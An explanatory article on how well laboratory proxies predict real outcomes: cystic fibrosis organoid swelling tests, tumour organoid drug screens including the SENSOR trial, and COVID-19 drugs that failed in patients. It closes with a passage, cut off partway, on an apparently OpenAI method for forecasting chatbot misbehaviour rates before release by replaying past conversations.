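In 2017 the FDA extended its approval of ivacaftor to additional rare mutations without requiring clinical data on them, a decision that *Therapeutic Approaches for Patients with Cystic Fibrosis* calls groundbreaking. The evidence came from a line of rat thyroid cells, not from organoids. Researchers engineer these cells to produce human CFTR with one chosen mutation, then measure how much chloride crosses the cells with and without the drug.

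Rat thyroid cells resemble a patient far less than an organoid does, since they aren't human and have none of the patient's other genes. But the FDA needed to know whether ivacaftor could improve the function of a channel with a given mutation, and that can be measured in rat cells engineered to make the channel.

Berkers and colleagues attribute the decision to the cell data and the drug's mode of action. Because ivacaftor acts directly on the channel, a mutant channel that responds in a cell has a good chance of responding in a person. Ivacaftor was also already on the market. Trials in people with other mutations had shown that it improved lung function, and doctors knew its main side effects. The laboratory evidence only had to show that a known benefit extended to additional mutations, which is much easier than showing that a new drug is safe and effective.

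The FDA took the same approach with later modulators, but the European Medicines Agency did not. *CFTR Modulator Response in Nasal Organoids Derived from People with Cystic Fibrosis* describes how US doctors, after the American approvals, treated people whose mutations had responded to a three-drug combination in the laboratory. The results provided some of the missing clinical evidence and, together with laboratory data, supported a recent European decision to allow the combination for a much wider range of mutations.

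The European Medicines Agency still wants clinical data in every application. Its draft guideline gives laboratory evidence "critical weight" for people without F508del, and recommends that companies use a validated or qualified test where one exists. The agency has supported the swelling test's development but has not qualified it. According to the European Cystic Fibrosis Society's *ECFS WG Annual Report 2026* (2026), the working group on intestinal organoids was still comparing laboratories' methods and expected talks with the agency to resume that year.

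### What swelling can and cannot predict

The swelling test is an unusually direct proxy. A modulator is supposed to make CFTR carry chloride, and the test measures the fluid that moves when it does. The cells also carry all of the patient's genes, including the mutations. Most cancers have no single defect that can be measured this way, which makes tumour organoids a harder case.

*Correction of CFTR function in nasal epithelial cells from cystic fibrosis patients* argues that a test meant to predict lung benefit should use airway tissue, because gut cells have different patterns of gene activity and proteins. That is a fair concern, and researchers have since grown organoids from nasal cells. Still, the swelling of rectal organoids is linked to lung function in patients, which suggests that gut tissue preserves enough of the biology relevant to CFTR.

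The dose is another weak point. Berkers and colleagues based their laboratory concentrations of ivacaftor and lumacaftor on average levels in patients' blood. They had no such data for genistein and curcumin, and acknowledge that they may have given the organoids too much and so overestimated the compounds' effects in people.

Organoids may correctly predict a drug's effect on the channel without predicting its effect on the lungs. In patients who started with lung function below 40% or above 90%, swelling tracked the change in sweat chloride as well as it did in everyone else, but showed no clear relationship with the change in lung function. This is probably because badly scarred lungs can't recover much and nearly normal lungs have little room to improve. The treatments in that study also lasted only four to eight weeks, whereas the European Medicines Agency recommends assessing lung function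 after at least six months.

The swelling test doesn't measure side effects either. The agency's draft guideline asks companies to monitor patients on modulators for liver damage, cataracts, rashes, depression and insomnia, none of which would show up in the swelling of rectal cells.

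## Tumour organoids: good correlations and a trial that did not help patients

Most cancers have no single defect like the faulty channel in cystic fibrosis, and chemotherapy kills cells in ways researchers only partly understand. Tumour organoid tests therefore use a cruder measure, whether a drug kills the cells or slows their growth.

Doctors badly need a test of this kind. In *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that cancer drugs work in only 25% of the people who take them. Genetic tests help with some drugs, but in *Patient-derived organoids as a predictive biomarker for treatment response in cancer patients*, Wensink, Elias and colleagues (2021) point out that most cancer drugs have no genetic marker to show who will benefit.

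### From a biopsy to a result

A doctor takes a small sample of the tumour, often from a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from the original site). Researchers grow the cells into organoids in a gel and check that the organoids are cancerous, because healthy cells from the same sample can outgrow the tumour cells. They divide the organoids among small wells, add the drug at a range of concentrations, and later measure how many cells in each well are still alive. In the 17 studies that Wensink and colleagues reviewed, the organoids were exposed to the drug for two to 24 days.

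A viability curve plots the share of surviving cells against the drug dose. Researchers commonly summarise it by the concentration that halves viability or by the area under the curve, which is small if the drug kills cells at low doses. To decide from either number whether to give the drug, they also need a cut-off below which they call an organoid sensitive.

Viability can be misleading when tumours grow at different speeds. Suppose 1,000 cells of a fast-growing tumour become 4,000 without the drug and 2,000 with it, so viability is 50%. In a slow-growing tumour, 1,000 cells become 2,000 without the drug and about 1,414 with it, so viability is 71%. The second tumour looks more resistant, but the drug has halved the growth rate of both. Some researchers use a score that corrects for this, GR = 2^(d/u) − 1, where *d* is the number of times the cells double with the drug and *u* is the number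 without it. A score of 1 means the drug had no effect, 0 means growth stopped, and a negative score means cells died. Both tumours in the example score 0.41.

### The first comparisons with patients

In 2018, Vlachogiannis, Hedayat and colleagues published the first sizeable comparison of organoid and patient responses, *Patient-derived organoids model treatment response of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers*. They took 110 biopsies from 71 people with advanced digestive cancers who had joined early-stage drug trials, and tested the resulting organoids on 55 drugs. In 21 cases, they could compare an organoid's response with the patient's response to the same treatment. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 93%. The organoids' predictions were right 88% of the time when they predicted a response and every time they predicted failure.

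Hans Clevers, an organoid pioneer who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that the team had "shown definitively that these organoids are predictive of response" (*Tumor Organoids Predict How Well Patients Respond to Cancer Drugs*). That claim was too strong for so few cases. The percentages are consistent with seven responses and 14 failures, and Li and colleagues give lower 95% confidence limits of 59% for sensitivity and 66% for specificity. Wensink and colleagues also count only 15 patients behind the 21 cases.

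Wensink and colleagues note that the regorafenib comparisons among the 21 results relied on organoids implanted in mice. Regorafenib works mainly by attacking the blood vessels that feed a tumour. Organoids have no blood vessels, so the drug had no effect on them in a dish, and testing them only there would have missed its benefit. Vlachogiannis and colleagues therefore implanted organoids in the livers of mice, where the tumours acquired a blood supply. Regorafenib then thinned the vessels in tumours from a patient who had responded to it for ten months, but not in tumours from a patient it had not helped.

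More convincing evidence came from another patient, who had one liver metastasis that stayed stable during treatment with the drug combination TAS-102 and another that grew rapidly. Organoids from the growing tumour needed about eight times as much of the drug for the same effect as those from the stable one. This is good evidence that organoids can capture real differences between tumours, but it also means that a single biopsy may not represent a patient with several tumours.

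### A test that worked for irinotecan

In *Patient-derived organoids can predict response to chemotherapy in metastatic colorectal cancer patients* (2019), Ooft, Weeber and colleagues tried to identify people whom standard chemotherapy would not help, so that doctors could spare them the side effects. They managed to grow organoids from 40 of the 63 biopsies that reached the laboratory. They could compare 35 of these organoids, from 29 patients, with what happened to the biopsied tumour. They counted treatment as a failure if that tumour progressed and as a success if it shrank or stayed stable.

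Ten of the patients received irinotecan alone. The researchers gave the organoids SN-38, the active substance the body makes from irinotecan. They chose the concentration at which the organoids differed most and classed any organoid with a GR score above 0.67 as resistant. They tested the cut-off by leaving out one patient at a time, as in the cystic fibrosis study, and classified eight of the ten correctly. The same procedure classified ten of 12 correctly among patients who took irinotecan with another drug, 5-fluorouracil. The paper's claim of more than 80% accuracy is based on these two results, but both are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that extend down to 44% and 52%.

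The researchers also applied the cut-off they had developed for the combination to the patients on irinotecan alone. This stricter check classified nine of the ten correctly. The tenth patient's tumour had stayed stable, but the organoids looked resistant, so a doctor who trusted the result would have withheld a useful drug. The abstract's claim that the test worked "without misclassifying patients who would have benefited from treatment" therefore does not hold for this check.

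The test failed for 5-fluorouracil plus oxaliplatin, another standard combination. Ooft and colleagues tested 16 organoids from ten patients, and none of their measures separated the tumours that progressed from those that did not. *Systematic review*, a survey of organoid studies in colorectal cancer, describes a second study that found no link between organoid results and patient outcomes for this combination. That study compared only five patients, according to Wensink and colleagues' figures.

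### Why oxaliplatin later gave a different answer

Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-derived organoids predict treatment response in metastatic colorectal cancer*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same combination, 5-fluorouracil and oxaliplatin. Patients responded 78% of the time when their organoids looked sensitive to it, and failed to respond 80% of the time when their organoids looked resistant. Patients with sensitive organoids also tended to live longer.

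The table compares the two studies. Its last row gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen responder as more sensitive than a randomly chosen non-responder. Ranking patients at random would give 0.5.

| | Ooft and colleagues | Smabers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organoids | 16 for this combination, from 10 patients | 42 across all treatments |
| Time of biopsy | Before treatment, and in some patients after it | Before a new treatment |
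| Laboratory measure | Growth, corrected for speed | Viability and corrected growth, each summarised in two ways |
| Outcome in patients | Whether the biopsied tumour progressed | Change in size of the biopsied tumour and of all measured tumours |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.56 for one combined score | 0.78 to 0.88 |

The earlier study's small size alone may explain the disagreement. Wensink and colleagues count only four cases of progression in its oxaliplatin group, and the confidence interval around 0.56 runs from 0.11 to the maximum of 1. The later result falls well inside that range. Ooft and colleagues wrote that the organoids "failed to predict outcome", but they had too little data to rule out a good test.

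How researchers measured patients' outcomes probably mattered too. Sorting tumours into those that progressed and those that did not discards information, because a tumour that halved in size counts the same as one that did not change. Smabers and colleagues used the actual change in size. Across all treatments, organoid sensitivity correlated with the change in the biopsied tumour at 0.41 to 0.49 and with the change in all measured tumours at 0.54 to 0.60. The second correlation is oddly high, since the organoids came only from the biopsied tumour. Perhaps errors in measuring each tumour partly cancel out when several are added together.

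Culture conditions also changed during the later study. The share of biopsies that produced organoids rose from 22% to 75%, which Smabers and colleagues link partly to better culture conditions and more experience. Culture conditions could also affect accuracy. Wensink and colleagues warn that an unsuitable growth medium favours some tumours over others, so the surviving organoids may be a biased sample. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the medium contributed.

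The later study took some precautions against bias. Smabers and colleagues explain in their methods that the people who judged patients' responses did not know the laboratory results, and that the company testing the organoids worked with coded samples. *Tumor organoids for testing metabolic flexibility in precision oncology*, a 2026 review, adds that the researchers had specified the oxaliplatin subgroup in advance. But they tried several measures of sensitivity, and this was an interim analysis, so the figures may fall when they test the remaining organoids.

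The correlations between organoid and patient responses are now hard to dismiss across many cancers. Li and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 79%, although the studies used widely varying cut-offs.

### The SENSOR trial

All of these studies compared organoids with treatments that doctors had chosen in the usual way. In the SENSOR trial, the organoids helped choose the treatment. *Prospective experimental treatment of colorectal cancer patients based on organoid drug responses* (Ooft, Weeber and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which the Netherlands Cancer Institute ran between 2016 and 2019 for people with incurable metastatic colorectal cancer.

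Doctors took a biopsy before each patient's last round of standard treatment. During that treatment, the laboratory grew organoids from the biopsy and tested eight drugs on them that were either experimental or approved for other uses. If the standard treatment stopped working and the organoids had responded clearly to one of the drugs, the patient could receive that drug. The researchers aimed for an objective response, meaning that scans showed the tumours had shrunk substantially, in at least 20% of patients.

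*Selecting cancer patients for treatment using Tumor Organoids, the SENSOR study* (2021), the researchers' results filing in the EU Clinical Trials Register, shows that few people reached that stage.

| Stage | Patients lost | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | | 61 |
| No biopsy | 7 | 54 |
| Organoids did not grow | 23 | 31 |
| No drug screen | 6 | 25 |
| No drug worked in the organoids | 6 | 19 |
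| A drug worked, but the patient never started it | 13 | 6 |

Three of the six took vistusertib and three took capivasertib. Both drugs block signals that help cancer cells grow, at different points on the same pathway. None of the six had an objective response. Li and colleagues report that two were stable at first, but one of these then developed brain metastases and the other's cancer was growing again at two months. Two more had progressed by their first scan. The last two got worse before their first scan, one with brain metastases and the other with a blocked intestine.

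Even if the test had been perfect and all six treated patients had responded, they would have made up only 10% of the 61 people who enrolled. Ooft and colleagues concluded that organoids had "limited value" for these patients, because so many never reached treatment and the treatment did not work in those who did.

### Why none of the six responded

Six patients are too few to show that the trial would have missed its target. If the true response rate had been 20%, there would have been a 26% chance of seeing no responses in six patients. The 95% confidence interval for zero responses in six patients extends to 46%.

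The result does count against the more optimistic view that a drug which works in organoids will usually work in the patient. Even counting the two patients who were briefly stable, the trial had only two successes in six. If such predictions were right 78% of the time, as Smabers and colleagues later found for standard chemotherapy, the chance of two or fewer successes would be about 2%. Something about these drugs, these patients or the way the researchers used the test made its predictions less reliable.

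Patients had a round of chemotherapy between the first biopsy and the new treatment, which could have changed their tumours. To check for this, doctors took a second biopsy just before the new treatment. *The Efficacy of Using Patient-Derived Organoids to Predict Treatment Response* reports that organoids grown from the second biopsy were still sensitive. This suggests the original organoids were not out of date, although the second biopsy could not represent every tumour in the body.

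False predictions are a more likely explanation, partly because the researchers tested eight drugs on each tumour. At the pooled specificity of 79%, each useless drug has a 21% chance of looking effective. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of eight useless drugs would look effective would be 1 − 0.79⁸, or 85%. In SENSOR, 19 of the 25 screened tumours (76%) responded to at least one drug. The calculation is rough, because similar drugs probably give false results on the same tumours and SENSOR's criteria may have been stricter than those of the pooled studies. Still, false positives alone could produce about this many responses, so the number of responses is no evidence that any of the drugs worked.

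The drugs' low chance of success makes this problem worse. If 25% of patients respond to a drug, about 59% of the responses predicted by a test with the pooled sensitivity and specificity will be correct, but this falls to about 19% if only 5% of patients respond. *The Efficacy of Using Patient-Derived Organoids to Predict Treatment Response* notes that drugs against the pathway targeted in SENSOR have had limited success in colorectal cancer because of tumour resistance and side effects.

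A drug can also affect tumour cells as predicted without producing a response in the patient. A drug that halves an organoid's growth rate gives it a GR score of 0.41, and the 2019 irinotecan test would have classed that organoid as sensitive. But a tumour growing at half its former rate will eventually count as progression on a scan. For a patient to have an objective response, the drug has to kill cells faster than the tumour replaces them.

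The dose may also have been too low, because side effects limit how much of a drug patients can take. Some of the drug may never reach the middle of a tumour with a poor blood supply. Measuring drug levels in the patients' tumours could test this explanation.

The patients' poor health clearly limited the trial. Thirteen people whose organoids had responded to a drug never started it, and Ooft and colleagues list deterioration during standard treatment among the problems that future trials must plan for. Late-stage illness may also have hidden some benefit in the six who did start, since two of them got worse before their first scan, perhaps too soon for the drug to have worked.

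SENSOR does not show how much each of these mattered. A larger trial would settle whether the true response rate was below 20%, but distinguishing a false prediction from an inadequate dose would also require measurements that scans do not provide.

### Predicting a response and choosing a treatment

According to Wensink and colleagues, a test of this kind must give accurate and repeatable measurements, its results must match what happens to patients, and using it must leave patients better off than standard care does. The correlation studies address the second requirement, and SENSOR was an early attempt at the third.

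A test can predict responses well without helping anyone choose a drug. In the 2019 irinotecan study, most organoids were either sensitive to both irinotecan's active form and 5-fluorouracil or resistant to both. Only two of the 12 in the combination group were sensitive to one and resistant to the other. If that pattern is common, organoids may be better at identifying patients who will do well on chemotherapy in general than at showing which chemotherapy to give. Patients with sensitive organoids went a median of 169 days before their cancer progressed, against 58 days for those with resistant ones. Part of this large difference could arise because some tumours are less aggressive whatever the treatment.

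The benefit also depends on what a doctor can do with the result. If a test shows that irinotecan will fail and another effective drug is available, the patient may live longer. If no other drug works, the patient at least avoids the side effects. With the 2025 oxaliplatin test, however, one in five patients whose organoids looked resistant responded anyway. Withholding the drug from them could do serious harm, unless the alternative was about as good.

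A later Danish trial used drugs that had already shown some activity in clinical trials. *Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids* reports that the trial enrolled 90 people whose cancer had progressed despite standard treatment. Organoid tests suggested at least one drug for 44 of them, and 34 started treatment. Two months later, 17 of the 34 were alive and their cancer had not progressed, according to *Tumor organoids for testing metabolic flexibility in precision oncology*. Far more patients reached treatment than in SENSOR, but the trial had no comparison group, so some of the 17 might have done as well on a drug their doctors chose without the test.

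The drug given to patients can also differ from the one tested on organoids. Researchers in Utrecht based a trial called RASTRIC on an organoid screen that included trametinib, but they gave patients binimetinib, which has the same target. *From organoids to patients* explains that they had to pay for the drugs themselves and expected binimetinib's patent to expire first. This was a reasonable decision, but it meant the trial also depended on the two drugs having similar effects.

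### Randomised trials

The most direct way to measure the benefit is to randomly assign patients to treatment guided by organoid results or to their doctors' usual choice. No trial of this kind appears to have reported whether patients do better with organoid guidance. Li and colleagues found 97 registered trials of tumour organoid tests, but most only observe patients and most are still running. Yue, Carchidi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Patient‐Derived Organoids*, likewise find few studies that rigorously use organoid results to make treatment decisions as they arise.

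The nearest positive result comes from ChemoID, a test that does not use organoids. It exposes cells from a patient's tumour to chemotherapy drugs, with particular attention to the stem cells that can regrow a cancer. In a randomised trial in recurrent ovarian cancer, doctors in both groups chose from the same list of treatments, but only one group used ChemoID to choose. Oncology Nursing News' *Chemotherapeutic Assay Selects Effective Treatments for Ovarian Cancer* reports that 85% of patients in the ChemoID group benefited, compared with 24% in the other group. This shows that testing drugs on a patient's own cells can improve the choice of treatment, but it supports organoids only indirectly, because the cells, the laboratory methods and the cancer were all different.

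Results from PASS-01, a pancreatic cancer trial, are much harder to interpret. Let's Win, a patient organisation, reports that people whose second treatment was guided by the trial's laboratory findings survived a median of 5.4 months, against 4.4 months for those who had standard chemotherapy. The difference could easily reflect which patients were well enough to receive a guided treatment. It is also unclear how often organoids, rather than genetic tests, determined the choice of treatment.

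One randomised trial of organoid-guided treatment for advanced abdominal cancers was withdrawn before it started, according to Veeva's *patient derived organoid pdo guided versus conventional therapy*. FindATrial's *Personalized treatment using patient-derived organoids for breast cancer* describes a larger planned trial at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, which will compare organoid-guided treatment with the physician's choice in 302 people whose breast cancer has returned or resisted treatment.

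Even 302 patients may not be enough, because the test can affect outcomes only for patients whose treatment it changes. If doctors would have chosen the same drug without the test for two-thirds of patients, the average benefit across the group is a third of the benefit to those whose drug changes. Detecting an effect a third as large takes roughly nine times as many patients.

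## COVID-19 drugs that worked in laboratory tissue and failed in patients

Most trials of organoid-guided cancer treatment are small or unfinished, but trials of COVID-19 drugs gave results much faster. In spring 2020, researchers were testing existing drugs on infected cells and organoids while hospitals were already giving some of the same drugs to patients in randomised trials. Soluble ACE2, imatinib and hydroxychloroquine all blocked the virus in some kind of laboratory tissue, but none achieved the main aim of the hospital trials described here.

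### Soluble ACE2

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, gets into a cell by attaching its spike protein to ACE2, a protein on the cell's surface. APN01, a drug from the Viennese company Apeiron Biologics, is a free-floating copy of ACE2 that the virus attaches to instead of the cell. ACE2 also breaks down angiotensin II, a hormone that promotes inflammation, so the drug might protect the lungs in a second way.

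Monteil, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition of SARS-CoV-2 Infections in Engineered Human Tissues*, tested the drug on blood-vessel and kidney organoids grown from stem cells. They mixed it with the virus for 30 minutes, exposed the organoids to the mixture for an hour and then washed it off. Three days later, the treated organoids contained significantly less viral RNA than untreated ones. The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000- to 5,000-fold reduction in virus, comes from monkey kidney cells, not the organoids.

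Monteil and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their experiment. They had studied only the first stage of infection and said they could not predict the drug's effects later in the disease. They had not used lung organoids, although the lung is the main target of COVID-19, and their organoids lacked the wider hormone system in which ACE2 works. Josef Penninger, one of the paper's senior authors, founded Apeiron and owned shares in it.

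The trial started recruiting on 14 April 2020, ten days before the organoid paper came out. Apeiron had developed the drug after the 2003 SARS outbreak and already tried it in other lung diseases, so the organoids were only part of the case for testing it. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Recombinant human angiotensin-converting enzyme 2 (rhACE2) as a treatment for patients* (2022), 178 people with severe COVID-19 received infusions of APN01 or a placebo twice a day for up to a week. Within 28 days, nine of the 88 people on APN01 had died or needed invasive ventilation, compared with 12 of the 90 on placebo. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.52). Deaths alone were slightly more common with the drug (10%) than with placebo (8%).

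This result does not rule out a benefit from APN01. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and treatment centre, the odds ratio for death or ventilation was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.70, so the data are compatible with anything from a 77% reduction in the odds to a 70% increase. In *APEIRON's APN01 shows clinical benefits for severely ill COVID-19 patients*, APEIRON Biologics attributes the result to the small number of deaths and ventilations, which it says was due to better standard care.

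In its announcement, the company also cites two favourable results, but both are weak. Patients on APN01 spent about 1.3 more days off mechanical ventilation, but only in an analysis that left out everyone who had died. Counting the dead as having no ventilator-free days reduces the difference to 0.6 days. The company also says that viral RNA in the blood had fallen further from its starting level with APN01 on days 3 and 5. But the APN01 group's average on day 1 was about seven times the placebo group's, and a group that starts unusually high tends to fall further whatever its treatment. Many measurements were also missing, and by day 7 the APN01 group still had the higher average.

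### Imatinib

In *Identification of SARS-CoV-2 inhibitors using lung and colonic organoids*, Han, Duan and colleagues (2021) used tissue closer to the disease to screen approved drugs for ones that would keep the virus out of cells. The review *3D Lung Tissue Models for Studies on SARS-CoV-2 Pathophysiology and Therapeutics* lists three hits: the leukaemia drug imatinib, the immune suppressant mycophenolic acid, and the old malaria drug quinacrine.

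CounterCOVID, a trial in 13 Dutch hospitals, gave imatinib or a placebo for ten days to people who needed extra oxygen or had low oxygen levels. *Longitudinal plasma proteomics reveals biomarkers of alveolar-capillary barrier disruption* describes its main outcome as the time until a patient could do without ventilation and oxygen for more than 48 hours. Aman and colleagues reported the results for the 400 patients in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* in 2021. Imatinib did not shorten this time (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.20). Fewer people died on imatinib than on the placebo (8% against 14%), but after adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the confidence interval for this effect included the possibility of no benefit.

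A second Dutch trial gave the drug intravenously to patients already on ventilators. Atmowihardjo, Schippers and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficacy and safety of intravenous imatinib in COVID-19 ARDS* that the drug did not reduce fluid in the patients' lungs.

These trials are a poor check on the organoid result because their investigators had a different reason for expecting imatinib to work. *The INVENT COVID trial*, the protocol for the intravenous study, explains that imatinib strengthens blood vessel walls and so might stop fluid leaking into the lungs. It does not argue that the drug would block the virus. The review of lung models says that the organoid work, with other studies, led to clinical trials of imatinib, but CounterCOVID began enrolling in March 2020, before Han and colleagues had published anything on the subject. If imatinib did save lives in that trial, it may have done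 so through its effect on blood vessels, so a success would have told us little about the organoids.

At least one other trial did have an antiviral rationale. Its protocol, *Safety and Efficacy of Imatinib for Hospitalized Adults with COVID-19*, proposes that imatinib collects in certain compartments inside the cell and makes them less acidic, which makes it harder for the virus to get in. Hydroxychloroquine was supposed to work in much the same way.

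### Hydroxychloroquine

Early in 2020, several laboratories found that the closely related malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine stopped SARS-CoV-2 in Vero cells, a line of cells from the kidney of an African green monkey. Virologists like Vero cells because viruses grow well in them. *Why Certain Repurposed Drugs Are Unlikely to Be Effective Antivirals* suggests that this is because the cells' interferon response, an early defence against viruses, is defective. According to *Update on Antiviral Strategies Against COVID-19*, the cell results and early clinical reports, including a seriously flawed study, helped both drugs get emergency authorisation in the United States in March 2020.

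The virus enters monkey kidney cells, known as Vero cells, and human lung cells by different routes. After it attaches to ACE2, one of the cell's enzymes has to cut the spike protein before the virus can get in. A Vero cell takes the virus into an endosome, a small acidic compartment, where the enzyme cathepsin L makes the cut. Cathepsin L needs acid, so hydroxychloroquine stops the virus there by making the endosome less acidic. The cells lining human airways have little cathepsin L, but they carry another enzyme, TMPRSS2, on their surface. TMPRSS2 can make the cut without acid, so hydroxychloroquine does little to stop the virus from entering these cells.

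*Chloroquine does not inhibit infection of human lung cells with SARS-CoV-2* (Hoffmann, Mösbauer and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation in ordinary Vero cells, Vero cells engineered to make TMPRSS2, and Calu-3 cells, which come from a human lung. Camostat, a drug that blocks TMPRSS2, served as a control. The table gives the concentration, in micromoles per litre, that halved the entry of harmless virus particles carrying the SARS-CoV-2 spike.

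| Drug | Vero | Vero with TMPRSS2 | Calu-3 (lung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroquine | 6.5 | No inhibition | 64.7 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 13.3 | No inhibition | 119 |
| Camostat | No inhibition | 5.7 | 0.083 |

The middle column shows that adding a single enzyme to the monkey cells was enough to make both malaria drugs ineffective and camostat effective. Hoffmann and colleagues then repeated the comparison between Vero and lung cells using chloroquine and the real virus. The drug blocked infection in Vero cells but had no statistically significant effect in lung cells.

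Other laboratories found a smaller difference. *Quinine Inhibits Infection of Human Cell Lines with SARS-CoV-2* reports that both drugs inhibited the virus in Calu-3 cells at about 25 micromoles per litre. *Hydroxychloroquine-mediated inhibition of SARS-CoV-2 entry is attenuated by TMPRSS2* estimates that tests in Vero cells overstated hydroxychloroquine's potency 10- to 40-fold, depending on how much TMPRSS2 the comparison cells made. These results suggest that hydroxychloroquine has some effect in lung cells, though a much weaker one than in Vero cells.

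Results from an airway chip matched those in patients better than results from Vero cells had. *A human-airway-on-a-chip* (Si et al., 2021) describes infecting chips lined with human airway cells using the same kind of harmless particle. At doses matching those in patients, hydroxychloroquine did not prevent infection, and neither did several other drugs that had worked in ordinary cell cultures. Amodiaquine, a related malaria drug, prevented infection in the chips and also protected hamsters from the real virus. Hamsters are also a proxy for patients, though, so the chip's positive result has weaker support than its negative one.

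The negative result agreed with what happened in patients. RECOVERY, a large British trial, compared 1,561 hospital patients on hydroxychloroquine with 3,155 who received usual care. Within 28 days, 27% of patients on the drug and 25% of those on usual care had died, according to the trial's 2020 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The rate ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23, so any reduction in deaths was probably no more than about 3%. RECOVERY is much stronger evidence of failure than the APN01 trial, whose results did not rule out a large benefit. US regulators withdrew hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorisation in June 2020.

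### Why the results did not transfer

There are at least four possible causes of these failures, and researchers have good evidence on them only for hydroxychloroquine.

| Possible cause | Soluble ACE2 | Imatinib | Hydroxychloroquine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tissue lacked a mechanism that matters in patients | Conjecture | Conjecture | Tested in cells |
| The drug's concentration in the body was too low | Conjecture | Conjecture | Supported by the chip and by modelling |
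| Treatment came after inflammation had taken over | Plausible, untested | Plausible, untested | Tested in part, and not a sufficient explanation |
| Less virus did not mean better survival | Viral data unclear | Conjecture | Unlikely, as animals showed no clear antiviral effect |

The missing mechanism for hydroxychloroquine was TMPRSS2, which Hoffmann and colleagues could test by adding it to the cells. Nobody has done a similar test for the other two drugs. Monteil and colleagues' organoids lacked an immune system and most of the hormone system that ACE2 belongs to, but nobody has shown that either absence changed the result, so they don't yet explain the drug's failure in patients.

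The effect of concentration is harder to separate from that of mechanism, because the airway chip differed from the Vero experiments in both cells and dose. The chip used human airway cells, and *Emerging preclinical evidence does not support broad use of hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19* says that each drug was passed through it at the peak concentration reported in human blood. Chloroquine had no significant effect there either, but the chip results alone can't show whether the cells or the dose made the difference. In *Translational Modeling of Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine Dosimetry in Human Airways*, Kolli, Calvino-Martin and Hoeng (2022) used a computer model of how the drugs build up inside cells. They found that it took higher concentrations to produce the same changes as in cell lines. Both problems were probably real, and either might have been enough to make the drug fail.

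Apeiron reports that angiotensin II fell in patients treated with APN01, so the drug clearly reached the blood in an active form. It is less clear whether enough of it reached the surface of the airways, where much of the virus is, because the drug is a large protein and the trial gave it through a vein. *Development of an aerosol intervention for COVID-19 disease* describes a later, inhaled version meant to neutralise the virus in the airways, which had passed safety tests in dogs and entered a first trial in healthy volunteers. Proteins in the blood bind about 95% of imatinib, the same complication that affected the liver chip's scores, so the free amount in patients may have been lower than in the organoids.

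The timing of treatment could explain much of why these drugs failed in patients. In the organoid experiment, researchers mixed APN01 with the virus before adding the virus to any cells. The patients had been infected for days and were already seriously ill. By that stage, much of the damage comes from the body's own inflammation, and RECOVERY found that dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses inflammation, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. A drug that only blocks the virus from entering cells could plausibly come too late. Boulware and colleagues tested earlier treatment with hydroxychloroquine in a 2020 randomised trial of people recently exposed to the virus. It did not significantly reduce illness, so late treatment can't be the whole reason that hydroxychloroquine failed. No similar trial has yet tested whether earlier treatment would help with APN01 or imatinib.

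The last possible cause is that organoids cannot show survival. A kidney organoid can contain more or less virus, but it can't develop respiratory failure, and a patient can die after the virus has gone. Measuring the virus in patients would help distinguish the possible causes. If a drug lowers the amount of virus and patients still do no better, the proxy correctly predicted the drug's effect on the virus, and the problem lies in the timing or in the link between virus and survival. If the amount of virus does not fall, the problem is the mechanism or the concentration. Animal studies suggest that hydroxychloroquine failed for one of these latter two reasons. *Update on Antiviral Strategies Against COVID-19* reports that it had no antiviral activity in hamsters or macaques, and that in ferrets it eased symptoms without lowering the amount of virus. For APN01, the cause remains unclear because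 the starting levels were unequal and measurements were missing.

### Three failures are not an error rate

These cases do not show that organoids are usually wrong about antiviral drugs. Only two of the three drugs had passed an organoid test, and the imatinib trials mostly tested something other than an antiviral effect. The cases are also well known partly because the drugs failed.

As in the SENSOR cancer trial, false positives make up a large share of the hits when few of the candidate drugs work. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 approved drugs, of which five help patients. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would find four of the five and wrongly flag about 50 others. If the laboratory picked three of the 54 or so hits at random for clinical trials, there would be about a 79% chance that all three would fail.

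The failures also don't show how often organoid tests wrongly reject drugs that work in patients. To estimate both kinds of error, researchers could run every drug tested in large COVID-19 trials, including the few antivirals that worked, through the same organoid test under coded labels.

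## Forecasting a chatbot's failures before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has checked a proxy test of its own models against real outcomes. Its researchers forecast how often an upcoming model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what the model did in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some forecasts were very accurate and one was wrong by a factor of 21.

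Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they are likely to make a model fail. These prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. A model that gives bad answers to 10% of the hardest prompts might do so in one in a thousand ordinary conversations, or one in a million. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from ordinary conversations instead.

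### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the current model's reply and everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
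4. Researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known misbehaviours. They then freeze the graders, which are instructions that another AI model follows to decide whether a reply counts as misbehaviour.
5. The share of new replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that misbehaviour.
6. After the release, researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

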